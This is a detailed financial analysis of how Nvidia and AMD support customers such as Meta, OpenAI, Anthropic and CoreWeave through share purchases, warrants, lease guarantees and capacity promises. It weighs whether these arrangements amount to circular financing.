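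Hürriyet Daily News used the Meta purchase to introduce a wider discussion of Nvidia's investments. Michael Cusumano, a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management, told the newspaper that Nvidia was "essentially becoming a bank". He thought Nvidia was smart to put its profits into infrastructure tied to purchases of its equipment, because the alternatives were worse. If Nvidia ran its own data centers, for example, it would compete with its biggest customers and might attract antitrust complaints.

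Gil Luria, head of technology research at D.A. Davidson, said Nvidia finds parts of the AI industry that are not investing enough and fills the gaps. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that AI developers are the first startups to need tens of billions of dollars to get going.

These defenses fit Meta poorly. Meta is not underinvesting, it is not a startup, and neither company has published a condition tying the investment to Meta's orders. Nvidia described the investment as a way to strengthen the partnership, which may be close to the truth. Nvidia had money to invest, and buying a large customer's shares at the market price is a fairly cheap way to build goodwill.

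Paulo Carvão, a senior fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, saw nothing intrinsically wrong with Nvidia helping its clients, but said that closer relationships make it harder to judge how much demand will last. Luria said that Nvidia giving CoreWeave money to buy Nvidia chips is not as good as Microsoft buying chips because its customer OpenAI has a business customer willing to pay. By that test, Meta looks much more like Microsoft than CoreWeave, because it pays for most of its chips from its own advertising business. But the demand in Luria's Microsoft example comes from a customer paying for AI, and Meta does not expect its AI businesses to start adding revenue until 2027.

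## AMD's $1 billion purchase and the AMD shares promised to Meta

On October 27, 2026, AMD said it would invest $1 billion in the same Meta share offering as Nvidia. At the offer price of $625, that buys 1.6 million shares, less than 0.1 percent of Meta. Meta could end up owning much more of AMD, about 9 percent. In February, AMD had promised Meta up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing, provided that Meta bought enough AMD chips and AMD's share price rose far enough. At $600 each, those shares would be worth $96 billion.

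### AMD's announcement

AMD announced the investment together with news about its hardware. Dina reports that Meta has installed and is testing the first of AMD's Helios systems, which are racks of 72 AI chips each. AMD expects a broader deployment "in the near future". Meta will also deploy a version of AMD's Instinct AI chips customized for Meta's workloads.

Meta was already a large AMD customer. It has installed millions of AMD's EPYC general-purpose processors over several generations, and it uses older Instinct chips to train AI models and to rank and recommend content.

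AMD made the larger commitment for its size. Its $1 billion was about 7.5 percent of its third-quarter revenue, whereas Nvidia's $3 billion was 2.6 percent of its own. But AMD's $1 billion was still small next to what Meta plans to buy. AMD (2026) told investors in February that it expected "significant double digit billions of dollars" of revenue from each gigawatt of chips it sold to Meta. (Companies measure orders this large by the power the hardware will draw.) Even at the bottom of that range, $1 billion would cover no more than a tenth of the first gigawatt.

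The $1 billion figure that press reports also give for Broadcom's purchase is an inference. Deutscher subtracted Nvidia's $3 billion and AMD's $1 billion from the $5 billion that the three suppliers had indicated they might spend, and concluded that Broadcom would probably buy the remaining $1 billion. The suppliers' indication was not binding, and Broadcom does not appear to have confirmed any purchase.

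### What Meta must do to get the AMD shares

AMD granted Meta the warrant on February 23, 2026, as part of an agreement to supply up to six gigawatts of Instinct chips. AMD modeled it closely on one it had given OpenAI four months earlier. The table compares the terms of the two warrants, as stated in AMD's filings.

| | Meta | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date granted | February 23, 2026 | October 5, 2025 |
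| Maximum number of AMD shares | 160 million | 160 million |
| Price per share | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| Binding order | First gigawatt | First gigawatt |
| Purchases needed for all the shares | Six gigawatts | Six gigawatts |
| Highest AMD share price threshold | $600 | $600 |
| Expires | February 23, 2031 | October 5, 2030 |

Meta would pay only $1.6 million for all 160 million shares, and it could give up a few of the shares instead of paying cash. At $600 a share, it would give up about 2,700.

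The shares vest in batches, and each batch depends on both Meta's purchases and AMD's share price. The first batch vests when AMD has shipped the first gigawatt, and the last only when Meta has bought all six. The share price threshold rises with each batch, reaching $600 for the last. Meta must also meet certain technical and commercial conditions before it can exercise its right to the vested shares. It loses any shares it has not earned before the warrant expires, so it has five years to buy all six gigawatts.

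AMD redacted the schedules that set out these conditions, so outsiders do not know how many shares are in each batch, what the lower price thresholds are, or whether AMD's share price must stay above a threshold for a minimum time.

### What happened when AMD passed $600

AMD's shares traded just below $200 when the companies signed the deal in February, according to Tom's Hardware. Insider Monkey's *AMD Crossed $600, So Does Meta Get 160 Million AMD Shares* reports that they had passed $600 by early October, taking AMD's market value beyond $1 trillion. That met the deal's highest price threshold, which had looked remote at signing.

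Meta almost certainly received no shares, because it had not yet bought enough chips. AMD's data center revenue was $8.5 billion in the third quarter, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026). AI chips brought in less than half of that, or under $4.3 billion from all customers combined, since AMD expected them to overtake its server processors only in the fourth quarter. Meta's first gigawatt of chips alone should cost more than $10 billion. AMD began shipping its Helios racks in volume only that quarter, and Meta was still testing its first ones in late October.

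The rise may have permanently met the share price condition, leaving Meta only to buy the chips and meet the other terms. But if the contract requires AMD's shares to be above $600 when Meta reaches each purchase milestone, the October peak won't satisfy the condition. The difference could matter because the shares soon fell, closing at $504.80 on October 30 and $466.84 on November 2, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Reports Record $13.38 Billion Quarter as Options Trade Nears Expiry* (2026). At the lower price, 160 million shares are worth about $75 billion, $21 billion less than at $600.

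### How large the discount could be

The size of Meta's discount depends on what six gigawatts of chips cost, which neither company has published. Tom's Hardware cites a Wall Street Journal report that the deal is worth more than $100 billion. The table shows how large a discount $96 billion of shares would be at three possible prices for the chips.

| Assumed price per gigawatt | Price of six gigawatts | $96 billion of AMD shares as a share of that price |
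| --- | --- | --- |
| $16.7 billion | $100 billion | 96% |
| $25 billion | $150 billion | 64% |
| $35 billion | $210 billion | 46% |

In the first row, Meta would get its chips almost free. Even in the last, it would recover nearly half of what it paid.

The shares AMD promised to Meta could be worth more than AMD's gross profit on the chips. AMD's overall gross margin was 56 percent in the third quarter, according to Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026). At that margin, $150 billion of sales would produce $84 billion of gross profit, $12 billion less than the value of the shares.

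That comparison makes the deal look worse for AMD than it was at signing. In February, at just under $200 a share, 160 million shares were worth a little less than $32 billion. Meta could not get them all unless the price tripled, so a fair estimate of the warrant's value would have been well below that. The discount grew so large only because AMD's shares rose so much.

### Who pays for it

The warrant costs AMD almost no cash but would dilute its existing shareholders. AMD had 1.63 billion shares outstanding at the end of January, according to its *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026). If it issued another 160 million to Meta, Meta would own 8.9 percent of the new total. If OpenAI also earned all its shares, the two customers would together own 16.4 percent.

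Existing shareholders still come out ahead if Meta's orders raise AMD's value by a larger percentage than the warrant raises the number of shares. For Meta's warrant alone, the break-even point is 9.8 percent. If AMD would have been worth $500 billion without the deal, it must be worth at least $549 billion with it for those shareholders to avoid a loss.

Investors initially thought it was a good trade. Fortune (2026) reported that AMD's shares rose more than 9 percent before the market opened on the day of the announcement. That added nearly $30 billion to AMD's value, even though investors knew that AMD might issue the extra shares.

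As with other warrants that reward purchases, AMD should deduct the warrant's value on the grant date from its revenue as Meta buys the chips. If a customer pays $100 for chips and receives a warrant worth $15 on the day it is granted, the supplier reports $85 in revenue.

The deduction generally stays at $15 whatever happens to the share price. If the supplier's shares rise and the warrant becomes worth $45, the customer has in effect paid $55 for the chips, but the supplier's revenue is still $85. If the shares never reach the required price, the customer has paid the full $100, and revenue is again $85. Reported revenue therefore reflects the discount's expected value at the start, which may be far from what the customer ends up receiving.

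Some of the difference may appear elsewhere in AMD's accounts. Eastmoney reports that customer warrants led to large non-cash "fair value" adjustments in the third quarter, which suggests that AMD is revaluing at least part of the warrants as its share price moves. The adjustments affected AMD's profit under standard US accounting rules, but not its free cash flow or its "non-GAAP" profit, which excludes items the company considers unrepresentative. AMD said when it announced the Meta deal that it expected the partnership to increase non-GAAP earnings per share. An investor who follows only that figure could miss a substantial part of what the warrants cost.

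### Is it circular financing?

AMD's $1 billion share purchase is circular in the usual way, but the warrant is not. Under the warrant, AMD pays no cash, and Meta must pay for chips before it receives any shares. ABI Research, a technology research firm, similarly distinguishes Nvidia, which has taken stakes in its customers, from AMD, whose customers can take a stake in it.

Critics can still argue that AMD is paying for orders. Tom's Hardware wrote that AMD is essentially "rewarding Meta with shares in its company" for buying its chips. The text of AMD's warrant for OpenAI explicitly describes it as a "material inducement" to sign the supply agreement and an incentive to make "substantial purchases". The equivalent paragraph in Meta's warrant leaves out that language, and AMD said the purpose was to align the two companies' interests, but the vesting conditions create the same incentive.

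AMD had good reason to offer Meta shares. Nvidia's data center revenue is nearly 13 times AMD's, and a customer that switches to AMD has to adapt its software and trust a newer system. If AMD had to offer shares equal to as much as a tenth of its existing total to win the order, Meta might have bought far fewer AMD chips at full price. An investor who sees six gigawatts of orders and assumes other customers would pay the same price without a warrant will overestimate demand for AMD's products.

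Large orders also make investors more optimistic about AMD, which pushes up its share price. This makes the warrant more valuable and gives the customer more reason to keep buying. But if AMD's shares stayed well below the later thresholds, Meta would lose much of its discount and might stop after the first gigawatt, the only one it has firmly agreed to buy.

AMD's defenders can reply that this is a volume rebate paid in shares. Suppliers in many industries charge large customers less for buying more, and nobody calls that circular financing. Meta and AMD agreed in the warrant to treat it for tax purposes as a "sales discount, allowance, or rebate". Meta gets no shares if it does not buy the chips, and few or none if AMD's share price does not rise, depending on the redacted thresholds. AMD also takes no credit risk, unlike a supplier that makes loans or guarantees, because it would cancel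 the unearned shares if Meta failed.

For Meta, the rebate explanation is mostly right. Meta can afford the chips, and the generous terms probably reflect its bargaining power more than any need for AMD's help. But unlike an ordinary rebate, the promised shares can grow in value from less than $32 billion to $96 billion if AMD's share price rises. They can also make Meta one of AMD's largest shareholders, which gives it a reason to prefer AMD even when a rival's chips are slightly better.

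Meta can sell the shares it earns under the warrant, and AMD agreed to help it register and sell them in large blocks. Meta could therefore use the proceeds from early batches to pay for later gigawatts. The cash would come from investors who buy AMD's shares on the stock market, and AMD would book it as revenue when Meta spent it on chips. This would be vendor financing in the broad sense, even though AMD would not have lent or invested any money. Meta has plenty of other ways to pay, so it does not need to do this.

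OpenAI's warrant has nearly identical terms, but OpenAI relies much more on outside money to pay for computing. It could have a strong reason to sell AMD shares as soon as it earns them and spend the proceeds on more chips, so its warrant is closer to financing than Meta's. The warrant still would not help with the first gigawatt, which OpenAI must pay for, or find a partner to pay for, before any shares vest.

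AMD has also agreed to a more conventional deal in which it invests in a customer, as Nvidia does in most of its arrangements with AI developers. *AMD is investing $5 billion in Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AMD agreed in July to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which will deploy two gigawatts of AMD's chips.

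## Nvidia's support for OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic depend on outside money much more than Meta does, and Nvidia has offered them far larger sums. Nvidia planned to buy up to $100 billion of OpenAI's shares, settled for $30 billion, and then guaranteed up to $105 billion of the costs of a data center that OpenAI will rent in Ohio. It also agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

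| Date | Nvidia's support for OpenAI | Amount | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | Share purchases as OpenAI built data centers | Up to $100 billion | Replaced by a smaller stake |
| February 2026 | Share purchase | $30 billion | Agreed |
| July 2026 | Guarantee for an Ohio data center | $250 billion | Press reports only |
| July 2026 | Financing for OpenAI's chip purchases | $350 billion | Press reports only |
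| August 2026 | Guarantee for the Ohio data center | Up to $105 billion | Signed |

### From $100 billion of shares to $30 billion

In September 2025, Nvidia, already an OpenAI shareholder, and OpenAI announced a plan for OpenAI to build data centers with at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages as OpenAI built them. Analysts estimated that Nvidia could earn as much as $500 billion in revenue from the deal, according to Fortune (2025).

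Investing in stages protected Nvidia from paying for data centers that OpenAI never built. It also tied Nvidia's money to its sales more closely than a single investment would have. Kahn reports that Nvidia also planned to lease chips to OpenAI instead of selling them all outright. OpenAI would then not have to record the chips' rapid loss of value as a cost, but Nvidia would bear that loss and might get back chips that nobody wanted.

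The plan was not a binding contract. In December 2025, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors, "We still haven't completed a definitive agreement." In February 2026, Nvidia agreed to take a $30 billion stake instead.

Nvidia's August 2026 filing shows that the rest of the original plan had lapsed, though it does not name the OpenAI stake. At the end of July, Nvidia had promised $25 billion of further equity investments in all companies combined, so it cannot have been bound to put another $70 billion into OpenAI. Nvidia probably paid for the OpenAI shares in installments, because it added only $17.9 billion to its stakes in private companies in the quarter that included February, and $13.1 billion in the next.

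OpenAI did not cut its planned purchases when Nvidia cut its investment. In August 2026, Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* put OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia systems through 2030, up from 10 gigawatts in the original plan. This suggests that most of the orders did not depend on the $70 billion that Nvidia cut. But the 12 gigawatts include 4.25 in Ohio that Nvidia is supporting in another way, and some of the commitments are only planned.

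The $30 billion could also account for only a small part of Nvidia's recent sales. Nvidia's revenue was about $294 billion in the first three quarters of its fiscal year. Even if OpenAI had received the full $30 billion in that time and spent it all on Nvidia hardware, directly or through cloud providers, it would have made up about 10 percent of that revenue. The true share must be lower, because OpenAI also has to pay for staff, electricity and the cloud providers' costs and profits.

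### The Ohio data center

In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg reported that Nvidia was considering a $250 billion guarantee for an OpenAI data center in southern Ohio. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* adds that Nvidia was reportedly considering a separate deal to finance OpenAI's purchase of $350 billion of Nvidia chips.

Nvidia announced a smaller guarantee on August 17. SB Energy, a developer owned by the Japanese investment company SoftBank, will build and own the data center at a former uranium enrichment site in Pike County. It will lease the building to OpenAI for 20 years.

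*OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) emphasized the gap between the reported $250 billion and the final $105 billion. Much of that gap may exist because Nvidia's guarantee covers only 4.25 of the 8 gigawatts OpenAI is to use at the site. If the $250 billion would have covered all 8, it came to about $31 billion per gigawatt, compared with $25 billion in the signed deal. Nvidia has an option to support the rest of the site later, which would bring its total guarantee to almost $200 billion at the same rate.

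The August deal also included an investment, but it was much smaller and was not in OpenAI. Nvidia (2026) said it would invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy, in which OpenAI and SoftBank had invested $1 billion a few months earlier, according to Rooprai and Bautzer (2026) in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*. OpenAI and its chip supplier, Nvidia, will therefore both own part of SB Energy, which is OpenAI's landlord.

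### What would make Nvidia pay

Nvidia published the guarantee contract with its August filing, although it blacked out many of the terms. Nvidia's obligations begin if OpenAI becomes insolvent or fails to pay what it owes under the lease, and SB Energy has the right to end the lease and intends to use it. Nvidia then has a limited time to check the facts and choose what to do. It can:

- take over the lease or pass it to a company it chooses
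- have SB Energy look for a new tenant
- have SB Energy put the property up for sale
- let the lease end
- put off the decision for up to a year while paying certain costs.

If Nvidia takes over the lease, it must pay the rent but can use the space or find another tenant. If it doesn't, it generally pays the difference between a guaranteed minimum value, set in advance for each lease, and what SB Energy recovers from a new tenant or a sale, according to a regulatory filing quoted by Universal Asset Owners (2026). For example, if the guaranteed value were $12 billion and SB Energy sold the property for $8 billion, Nvidia would owe $4 billion.

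If SB Energy seeks payment from Nvidia, it must also pursue OpenAI's parent company, which guarantees the lease too, and claim on any relevant insurance. Whatever it collects from them reduces Nvidia's maximum liability. OpenAI has also agreed to reimburse Nvidia for certain losses, but that promise would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent.

Nvidia has nothing at risk under the guarantee yet. SB Energy will build the data center in nine phases, and the guarantee for each phase generally takes effect when that phase's lease begins. Nvidia expects the first lease to begin in 2028. Nvidia owes SB Energy no compensation for a lost lease until the building is ready for use, so SB Energy and its lenders bear most of the risk that construction goes wrong.

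Nvidia's exposure will grow as the phases open and shrink as OpenAI pays its rent. OpenAI will have paid some rent on the early phases before the last one opens, so the exposure may never reach the full $105 billion. The guarantee also ends early if OpenAI gets a high enough credit rating.

But $105 billion would be a lot even for Nvidia. It is nearly twice the $56.6 billion in cash and debt securities that the company held at the end of July, and more than eight months of cash from operations at the pace of the first half of its fiscal year. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers were $540 billion in November, about five times as much.

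OpenAI will not move into the Ohio site before 2028, so the chips it installs there cannot have contributed to the revenue Nvidia reported through 2026. If the guarantee inflates demand, it will do so in later years.

### How the guarantee helps OpenAI

As Nvidia argues, AI developers can have plenty of customers and still lack the credit to secure a large data center themselves. A landlord has to believe that they will pay rent for 20 years. A guarantee gets around this problem as follows:

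1. SB Energy has to pay for buildings and power equipment long before it collects much rent, so it needs to borrow.
2. The lenders expect SB Energy to repay them out of OpenAI's rent. OpenAI loses money and relies on investors for more, so the lenders cannot be confident that it will pay for two decades.
3. Nvidia promises to cover a defined part of the loss if OpenAI defaults. For that part, lenders can rely on Nvidia's finances instead of OpenAI's.
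4. SB Energy can borrow more, and at a lower interest rate. This lets it build a larger data center or accept a lower rent.
5. OpenAI gets the building and fills it with Nvidia's hardware, which must be the only AI hardware there for at least 20 years, with limited exceptions.

A lower interest rate makes a big difference to a project that takes 20 years to pay off. Suppose a developer borrows $10 billion and repays it in equal yearly installments over that time. At 15 percent, the high end of what startups were paying for data centers in 2025, each installment is about $1.6 billion. At 8 percent, which is closer to what an established company might pay, it is about $1 billion. The developer saves almost $12 billion over the 20 years, more than it borrowed.

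According to the contract, SB Energy agreed to the lease "if and only if" Nvidia provided the guarantee. Guarantees often include such wording, and without Nvidia's, OpenAI might have found another backer or a smaller building. Still, the clause is much better evidence that a supplier's support changed a customer's plans than anything in the Meta deal, where other investors had ordered far more shares than Meta was selling.

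### Why not just buy more shares?

OpenAI would presumably prefer $105 billion in cash to a guarantee of the same amount, because it could spend the cash on anything, including staff or chips from AMD, which has promised to give OpenAI shares if it buys them. But Nvidia would have had to borrow heavily or sell investments to pay $105 billion in August, while it could sign the guarantee without paying anything.

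A guarantee from Nvidia can also reassure a landlord in a way that a purchase of OpenAI shares may not. A landlord who signs a 20-year lease cares whether the tenant will be able to pay in year 15, and OpenAI might spend the money from a share sale in two years. Nvidia's guarantee lasts as long as the lease, unless OpenAI's credit improves enough to make it unnecessary. The guarantee also doesn't dilute OpenAI's existing shareholders, because OpenAI issues no new shares.

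A guarantee can also cost Nvidia much less on average than a share purchase. Suppose Nvidia guarantees $10 billion, the tenant has a 30 percent chance of defaulting, and the landlord would recover half of the guaranteed value. Nvidia's expected cost is $1.5 billion, but the guarantee may let the landlord borrow several times that amount. Nvidia could support several such projects for the price of one $10 billion share purchase, as long as the tenants do not all default together.

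In return for its guarantee in Ohio, Nvidia gets the exclusive right to supply the site. Unlike shares, a guarantee does not give Nvidia a direct stake in the tenant's success. Nvidia estimates that equipping the first 4.25 gigawatts once would bring in $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue, and it expects OpenAI to replace the equipment several times during the lease. At Nvidia's current gross margin of about 75 percent, the first set of equipment would produce $112 billion to $150 billion of gross profit, which is more than the most Nvidia could owe under the guarantee.

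The guarantee supports the land, power and building, but OpenAI still has to pay for the equipment, including the chips. It would have to find $150 billion or more for the first set within a few years.

Nvidia may also end up helping with that. The guarantee contract has terms for equipment that Nvidia owns at the site, including a right to enter the building and repossess the equipment. Those terms would be useful if Nvidia leased chips to OpenAI, but they do not commit it to do so. In August, Nvidia also signed preliminary agreements with several large financial firms to raise more than $500 billion of outside money for AI infrastructure. Nvidia may choose to support part of the later value of some projects, but it expects the firms to assess the risks and provide the funding.

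### How investors and critics reacted

Analysts raised the circularity problem as soon as Nvidia announced the original $100 billion plan. Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein Research wrote that it would "clearly fuel 'circular' concerns". Jay Goldberg of Seaport Global Securities called such deals typical of "bubble-like behavior". Kahn noted, however, that Nvidia appeared to get a relatively small share of its revenue from sales it had helped finance.

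Investors reacted more sharply to the press reports in July 2026. Nvidia's shares were down 4.5 percent late that morning. Credit default swaps on Nvidia's debt, which pay out if Nvidia fails to repay it, had their largest price rise within a day since they began trading actively in November. Bond investors had good reason to care, because a guarantee moves part of the risk that OpenAI will fail from SB Energy's lenders to Nvidia, and therefore to Nvidia's own lenders.

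The possible cost of the guarantee alone cannot explain the size of the fall in Nvidia's shares. Nvidia was worth around $5 trillion, so a 4.5 percent fall erased about $225 billion. Investors would have had to expect Nvidia to pay nearly all of the $250 billion guarantee for its cost alone to explain that loss. They were probably also reacting to the possible $350 billion of chip financing, and to the suggestion that one of the most important users of Nvidia's chips could not pay for its plans without help. On the same day, Nvidia announced an investment in Safe Superintelligence, an AI startup that plans to use much more computing.

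The actual deal caused much less alarm. On August 17, Nvidia's shares were up almost half a percent during trading, slightly more than the Nasdaq, according to Benzinga (2026). Investors had known about the idea for weeks, and the amount was less than half what they had feared. They also knew the maximum amount, and that Nvidia would not have to pay anything for at least a year.

Press coverage was more skeptical. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) predicted that the deal would revive fears of a circular bubble that could threaten the financial system. Hong asked whether the investment or the revenue had come first.

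Nvidia denied that the Ohio deal was circular financing: "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." It compared the guarantee to the way it reserves memory and manufacturing capacity, and argued that other tenants could use the site if OpenAI left.

Nvidia is right that its own cash does not move in a loop as long as OpenAI pays its rent to SB Energy, because Nvidia then pays nothing under the guarantee. But the guarantee is still vendor financing, because it helps a customer get a building that it will fill with Nvidia's chips. OpenAI's rent money is also not entirely separate from Nvidia, which agreed six months earlier to invest $30 billion in OpenAI.

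The comparison with memory is only partly convincing. Memory that Nvidia reserves can go into products for any customer. In Ohio, Nvidia is relying on one tenant, and if that tenant fails, Nvidia's loss depends on how easily SB Energy can find another.

The State of AI, an industry commentary site, argues that the guarantee would come due just when a new tenant was hardest to find. That would depend on why OpenAI failed. If it had lost its customers to Anthropic or Google, those companies would need more computing capacity and might want the data center. If demand for AI had fallen everywhere, many data centers would be empty, with few tenants to fill them. Nvidia would then have to pay on its guarantee while its chip sales were also falling.

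### Anthropic and the route through Microsoft

In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, according to Fortune (2025). It also agreed to work with Nvidia on designing future chips and models. Nvidia's investment was subject to closing conditions, and Nvidia's August 2026 filing does not show how much of the $10 billion it had paid.

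Nvidia said Anthropic would initially adopt one gigawatt of its systems. At the prices implied by Nvidia's estimate for Ohio, a gigawatt of equipment would bring in $35 billion to $47 billion, at least three and a half times Nvidia's investment in Anthropic. The systems Anthropic uses first may be cheaper than those planned for 2028, but potential sales are still much larger than the investment.

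Nvidia's investment in Anthropic could return to Nvidia in three steps. Nvidia pays Anthropic for shares, Anthropic pays Microsoft for computing, and Microsoft buys chips from Nvidia. Only part of the money would return, because Microsoft also has to cover electricity, buildings and its own profit. For example, if Anthropic spent $10 billion on Azure and Microsoft spent 60 percent of that on Nvidia hardware, $6 billion would come back. Microsoft's own investment in Anthropic could return more directly, since Anthropic would be paying Microsoft.

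The two companies' investments could cover at most half of Anthropic's $30 billion Azure order. Anthropic has to get the rest from its customers or other investors, although the two investments may have made that money easier to raise.

Microsoft's role makes this arrangement safer for Nvidia than the one in Ohio. Microsoft can afford the chips without Nvidia's help, and it would probably buy them before Anthropic had paid for most of the computing. If Anthropic failed, Nvidia could lose its $10 billion stake, but Microsoft would already have paid for the chips and could rent them to someone else.

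The deal still raised doubts about demand. Daniel Newman, chief executive of the research firm Futurum Group, said investors had recently begun to ask, "Has there been too much exuberance? Is this demand real?" Anthropic's need for computing was probably real, but it did not have to buy from Nvidia. It already used chips designed by Amazon and Google, which both own stakes in it. In 2026, AMD agreed to invest in Anthropic, and Broadcom backed a deal to lease it chips. If Nvidia had not invested its $10 billion, Anthropic might well have bought a similar amount of computing but used fewer Nvidia chips.

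## Nvidia's stakes in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN

Microsoft could pay for Nvidia's chips whether or not Anthropic succeeded. AI cloud companies such as CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN have to raise most of the money for their chips from outside, so a supplier's help could matter more to them than to Microsoft. Nvidia has invested or promised to invest about $2 billion in each of the three. That would buy only a small fraction of the chips they plan to install, but it may help them borrow the rest of the money.

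### How an AI cloud company makes money

An AI cloud company contracts to supply a customer with computing power for several years. It then borrows money to buy chips, installs them in a data center that it often rents, and repays the loan from the customer's fees. It profits if the fees exceed what it pays for the chips, the building, electricity and interest.

CoreWeave had $846 million of interest costs in the third quarter of 2026 and $207 million of operating income, according to Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*. It owed about $46.9 billion at the end of September. If its average interest rate rose by one percentage point, it would pay roughly $117 million more each quarter, over half of that operating income.

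CoreWeave also depends on a few large customers. Microsoft provided about 67 percent of its revenue in 2025, according to its annual report, as quoted in *Primary documents*, a wiki about the company. CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for the first quarter, reports that its two largest customers provided 45 and 20 percent of revenue. If one of them left, CoreWeave would still have to pay its lenders and landlords. At the end of March it had signed at least $40.7 billion of leases that had not yet begun.

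### Nvidia's $2 billion in CoreWeave

Nvidia invested $100 million in CoreWeave in 2023, according to Techdatorom (2026). In January 2026 it bought another $2 billion of new shares at $87.20 each, which raised its stake to about 9 percent. CoreWeave's shares traded at around $93 on the day of the announcement, according to Fintool, so Nvidia does not seem to have overpaid.

Bloomberg's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion More in CoreWeave, Offers New Chip* (2026) called the investment the latest of the circular financing deals that had fueled concerns about a bubble. In their joint announcement, CoreWeave and Nvidia said they intended to speed up construction of more than 5 gigawatts of data centers by 2030 (CoreWeave, 2026). CoreWeave would run them on Nvidia's technology and be an early user of Nvidia's Rubin chips, Vera processors and BlueField storage systems. The companies warned that they still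 had to sign some of the agreements and might not complete them.

They also planned to use Nvidia's "financial strength" to help CoreWeave get land, power and buildings sooner, but did not explain how. Nvidia could do it by guaranteeing leases, as it later did for OpenAI in Ohio, and that could be worth much more to CoreWeave than $2 billion in cash.

CoreWeave spent $7.7 billion on property and equipment in the first quarter, so Nvidia's $2 billion would have covered about 23 days of that spending. It is about 5 percent of the $37 billion to $39 billion that CoreWeave expects to spend in 2026. Equipping the 5 gigawatts of capacity would cost $175 billion to $235 billion at the prices implied by Nvidia's estimate for Ohio, and $2 billion is about 1 percent of that.

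At the end of March, CoreWeave owed $4.7 billion under financing arrangements with other suppliers that manufacture some of its equipment, more than Nvidia invested in the company in January. This is straightforward vendor financing, but it has attracted much less attention than Nvidia's stake.

### Nvidia's promise to buy unsold capacity

Nvidia has also promised to rent some of CoreWeave's computing power if other customers don't. The promise is worth $6.3 billion and runs until April 2032. For example, if CoreWeave sets aside capacity that would rent for $100 million and customers take $70 million of it, Nvidia pays for the other $30 million.

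Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025) reports that the deal dates to April 2023. Nvidia said the agreement guarantees that AI computing capacity will be ready when needed, because large data centers take a long time to build. This is reasonable, since CoreWeave's customers might otherwise wait years for a new site. But by promising to rent its own chips back, Nvidia also takes on part of the risk that CoreWeave has bought too many.

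The promise gives CoreWeave modest protection. Spread evenly from September 2025, when CoreWeave disclosed the amount, it comes to slightly less than $1 billion a year, or about 7 percent of the revenue CoreWeave expects in 2026. It could help CoreWeave through a period of weak demand, but lenders could not count on it after CoreWeave had failed. Converge Digest reports that either company can end the agreement if the other commits a breach or enters bankruptcy proceedings that last more than 90 days.

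Nvidia's promises of this kind to AI cloud companies had grown to $36 billion by August 2026.

### How a stake could lower interest rates

When Nvidia buys shares in a company, it can reduce the interest rate that company pays on its loans. The company needs to borrow less against the same chips, so lenders would recover more of their money if it failed. Lenders may also think the company is less likely to fail, because Nvidia knows the industry well and would not want a large customer to collapse.

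This example does not use any company's actual terms. A cloud company buys $100 of chips. The lenders would get $60 for the chips if the company failed, and they want to earn 5 percent on average over one year. Without Nvidia, the owners put in $10 and the lenders $90. If Nvidia invests $20, the owners still put in $10 and the lenders put in $70.

| | Loan | Chance of failure | Interest rate lenders need | Interest for the year |
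| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No supplier stake | $90 | 10% | 9.3% | $8.33 |
| Supplier buys $20 of shares | $70 | 10% | 7.1% | $5.00 |
| Lenders also see less risk | $70 | 5% | 6.0% | $4.21 |

In the first row, the lenders have a 90 percent chance of getting back $90 plus interest and a 10 percent chance of getting only $60. They need $8.33 of interest to earn 5 percent on average. In the second row, they lose only $10 if the company fails, so they can charge less.

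The company could instead use Nvidia's $20 to grow. If lenders would still lend $90 for every $10 from shareholders, it could borrow $180 more and buy another $200 worth of chips.

### What happened to CoreWeave's interest rates

CoreWeave's borrowing costs differ greatly from one loan to another, as its figures for the end of March 2026 show.

| Debt | Amount owed | Effective interest rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
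| First equipment loan, due 2028 | $1.4 billion | 15% |
| Second equipment loan, due 2030 | $4.4 billion | 11% |
| Two later equipment loans, due 2030 and 2031 | $4.7 billion | 9% |
| Newest equipment loan, due 2032 | $1.3 billion | 7% |
| Senior notes, due 2030 and 2031 | $3.75 billion | 10% |

The newest loan's terms make it safer for lenders, so the fall from 15 to 7 percent can't simply be credited to Nvidia, even though CoreWeave signed the loan two months after Nvidia's $2 billion purchase. A separate CoreWeave subsidiary borrows the money and pledges nearly all its assets. The amount it can borrow depends on what the equipment cost and on whether the project is expected to earn enough to repay the debt. The subsidiary must also keep enough cash in reserve for about three months of payments and operating expenses.

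CoreWeave's senior notes are a better test of whether Nvidia's stake made borrowing cheaper for CoreWeave, because buyers of those notes rely on the whole company for repayment. Before Nvidia's purchase, CoreWeave sold notes at about 10 percent interest. In April 2026, three months after the purchase, it sold another $2.8 billion of notes at 9.75 percent. Any reduction due to Nvidia's stake was too small to show in these rates.

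By November, lenders were distinguishing even more sharply between CoreWeave and its customers. Dina cites a Bloomberg report that CoreWeave was discussing a new loan, tied to customer contracts, at a yield of 7 to 7.5 percent. That was about half the yield on its junk bonds, which implies that the bonds yielded roughly 14 to 15 percent. CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said the parent company did not intend to issue more unsecured debt at those yields through 2027. A contract with a reliable customer seems to lower CoreWeave's interest rate far more than having Nvidia as a shareholder does.

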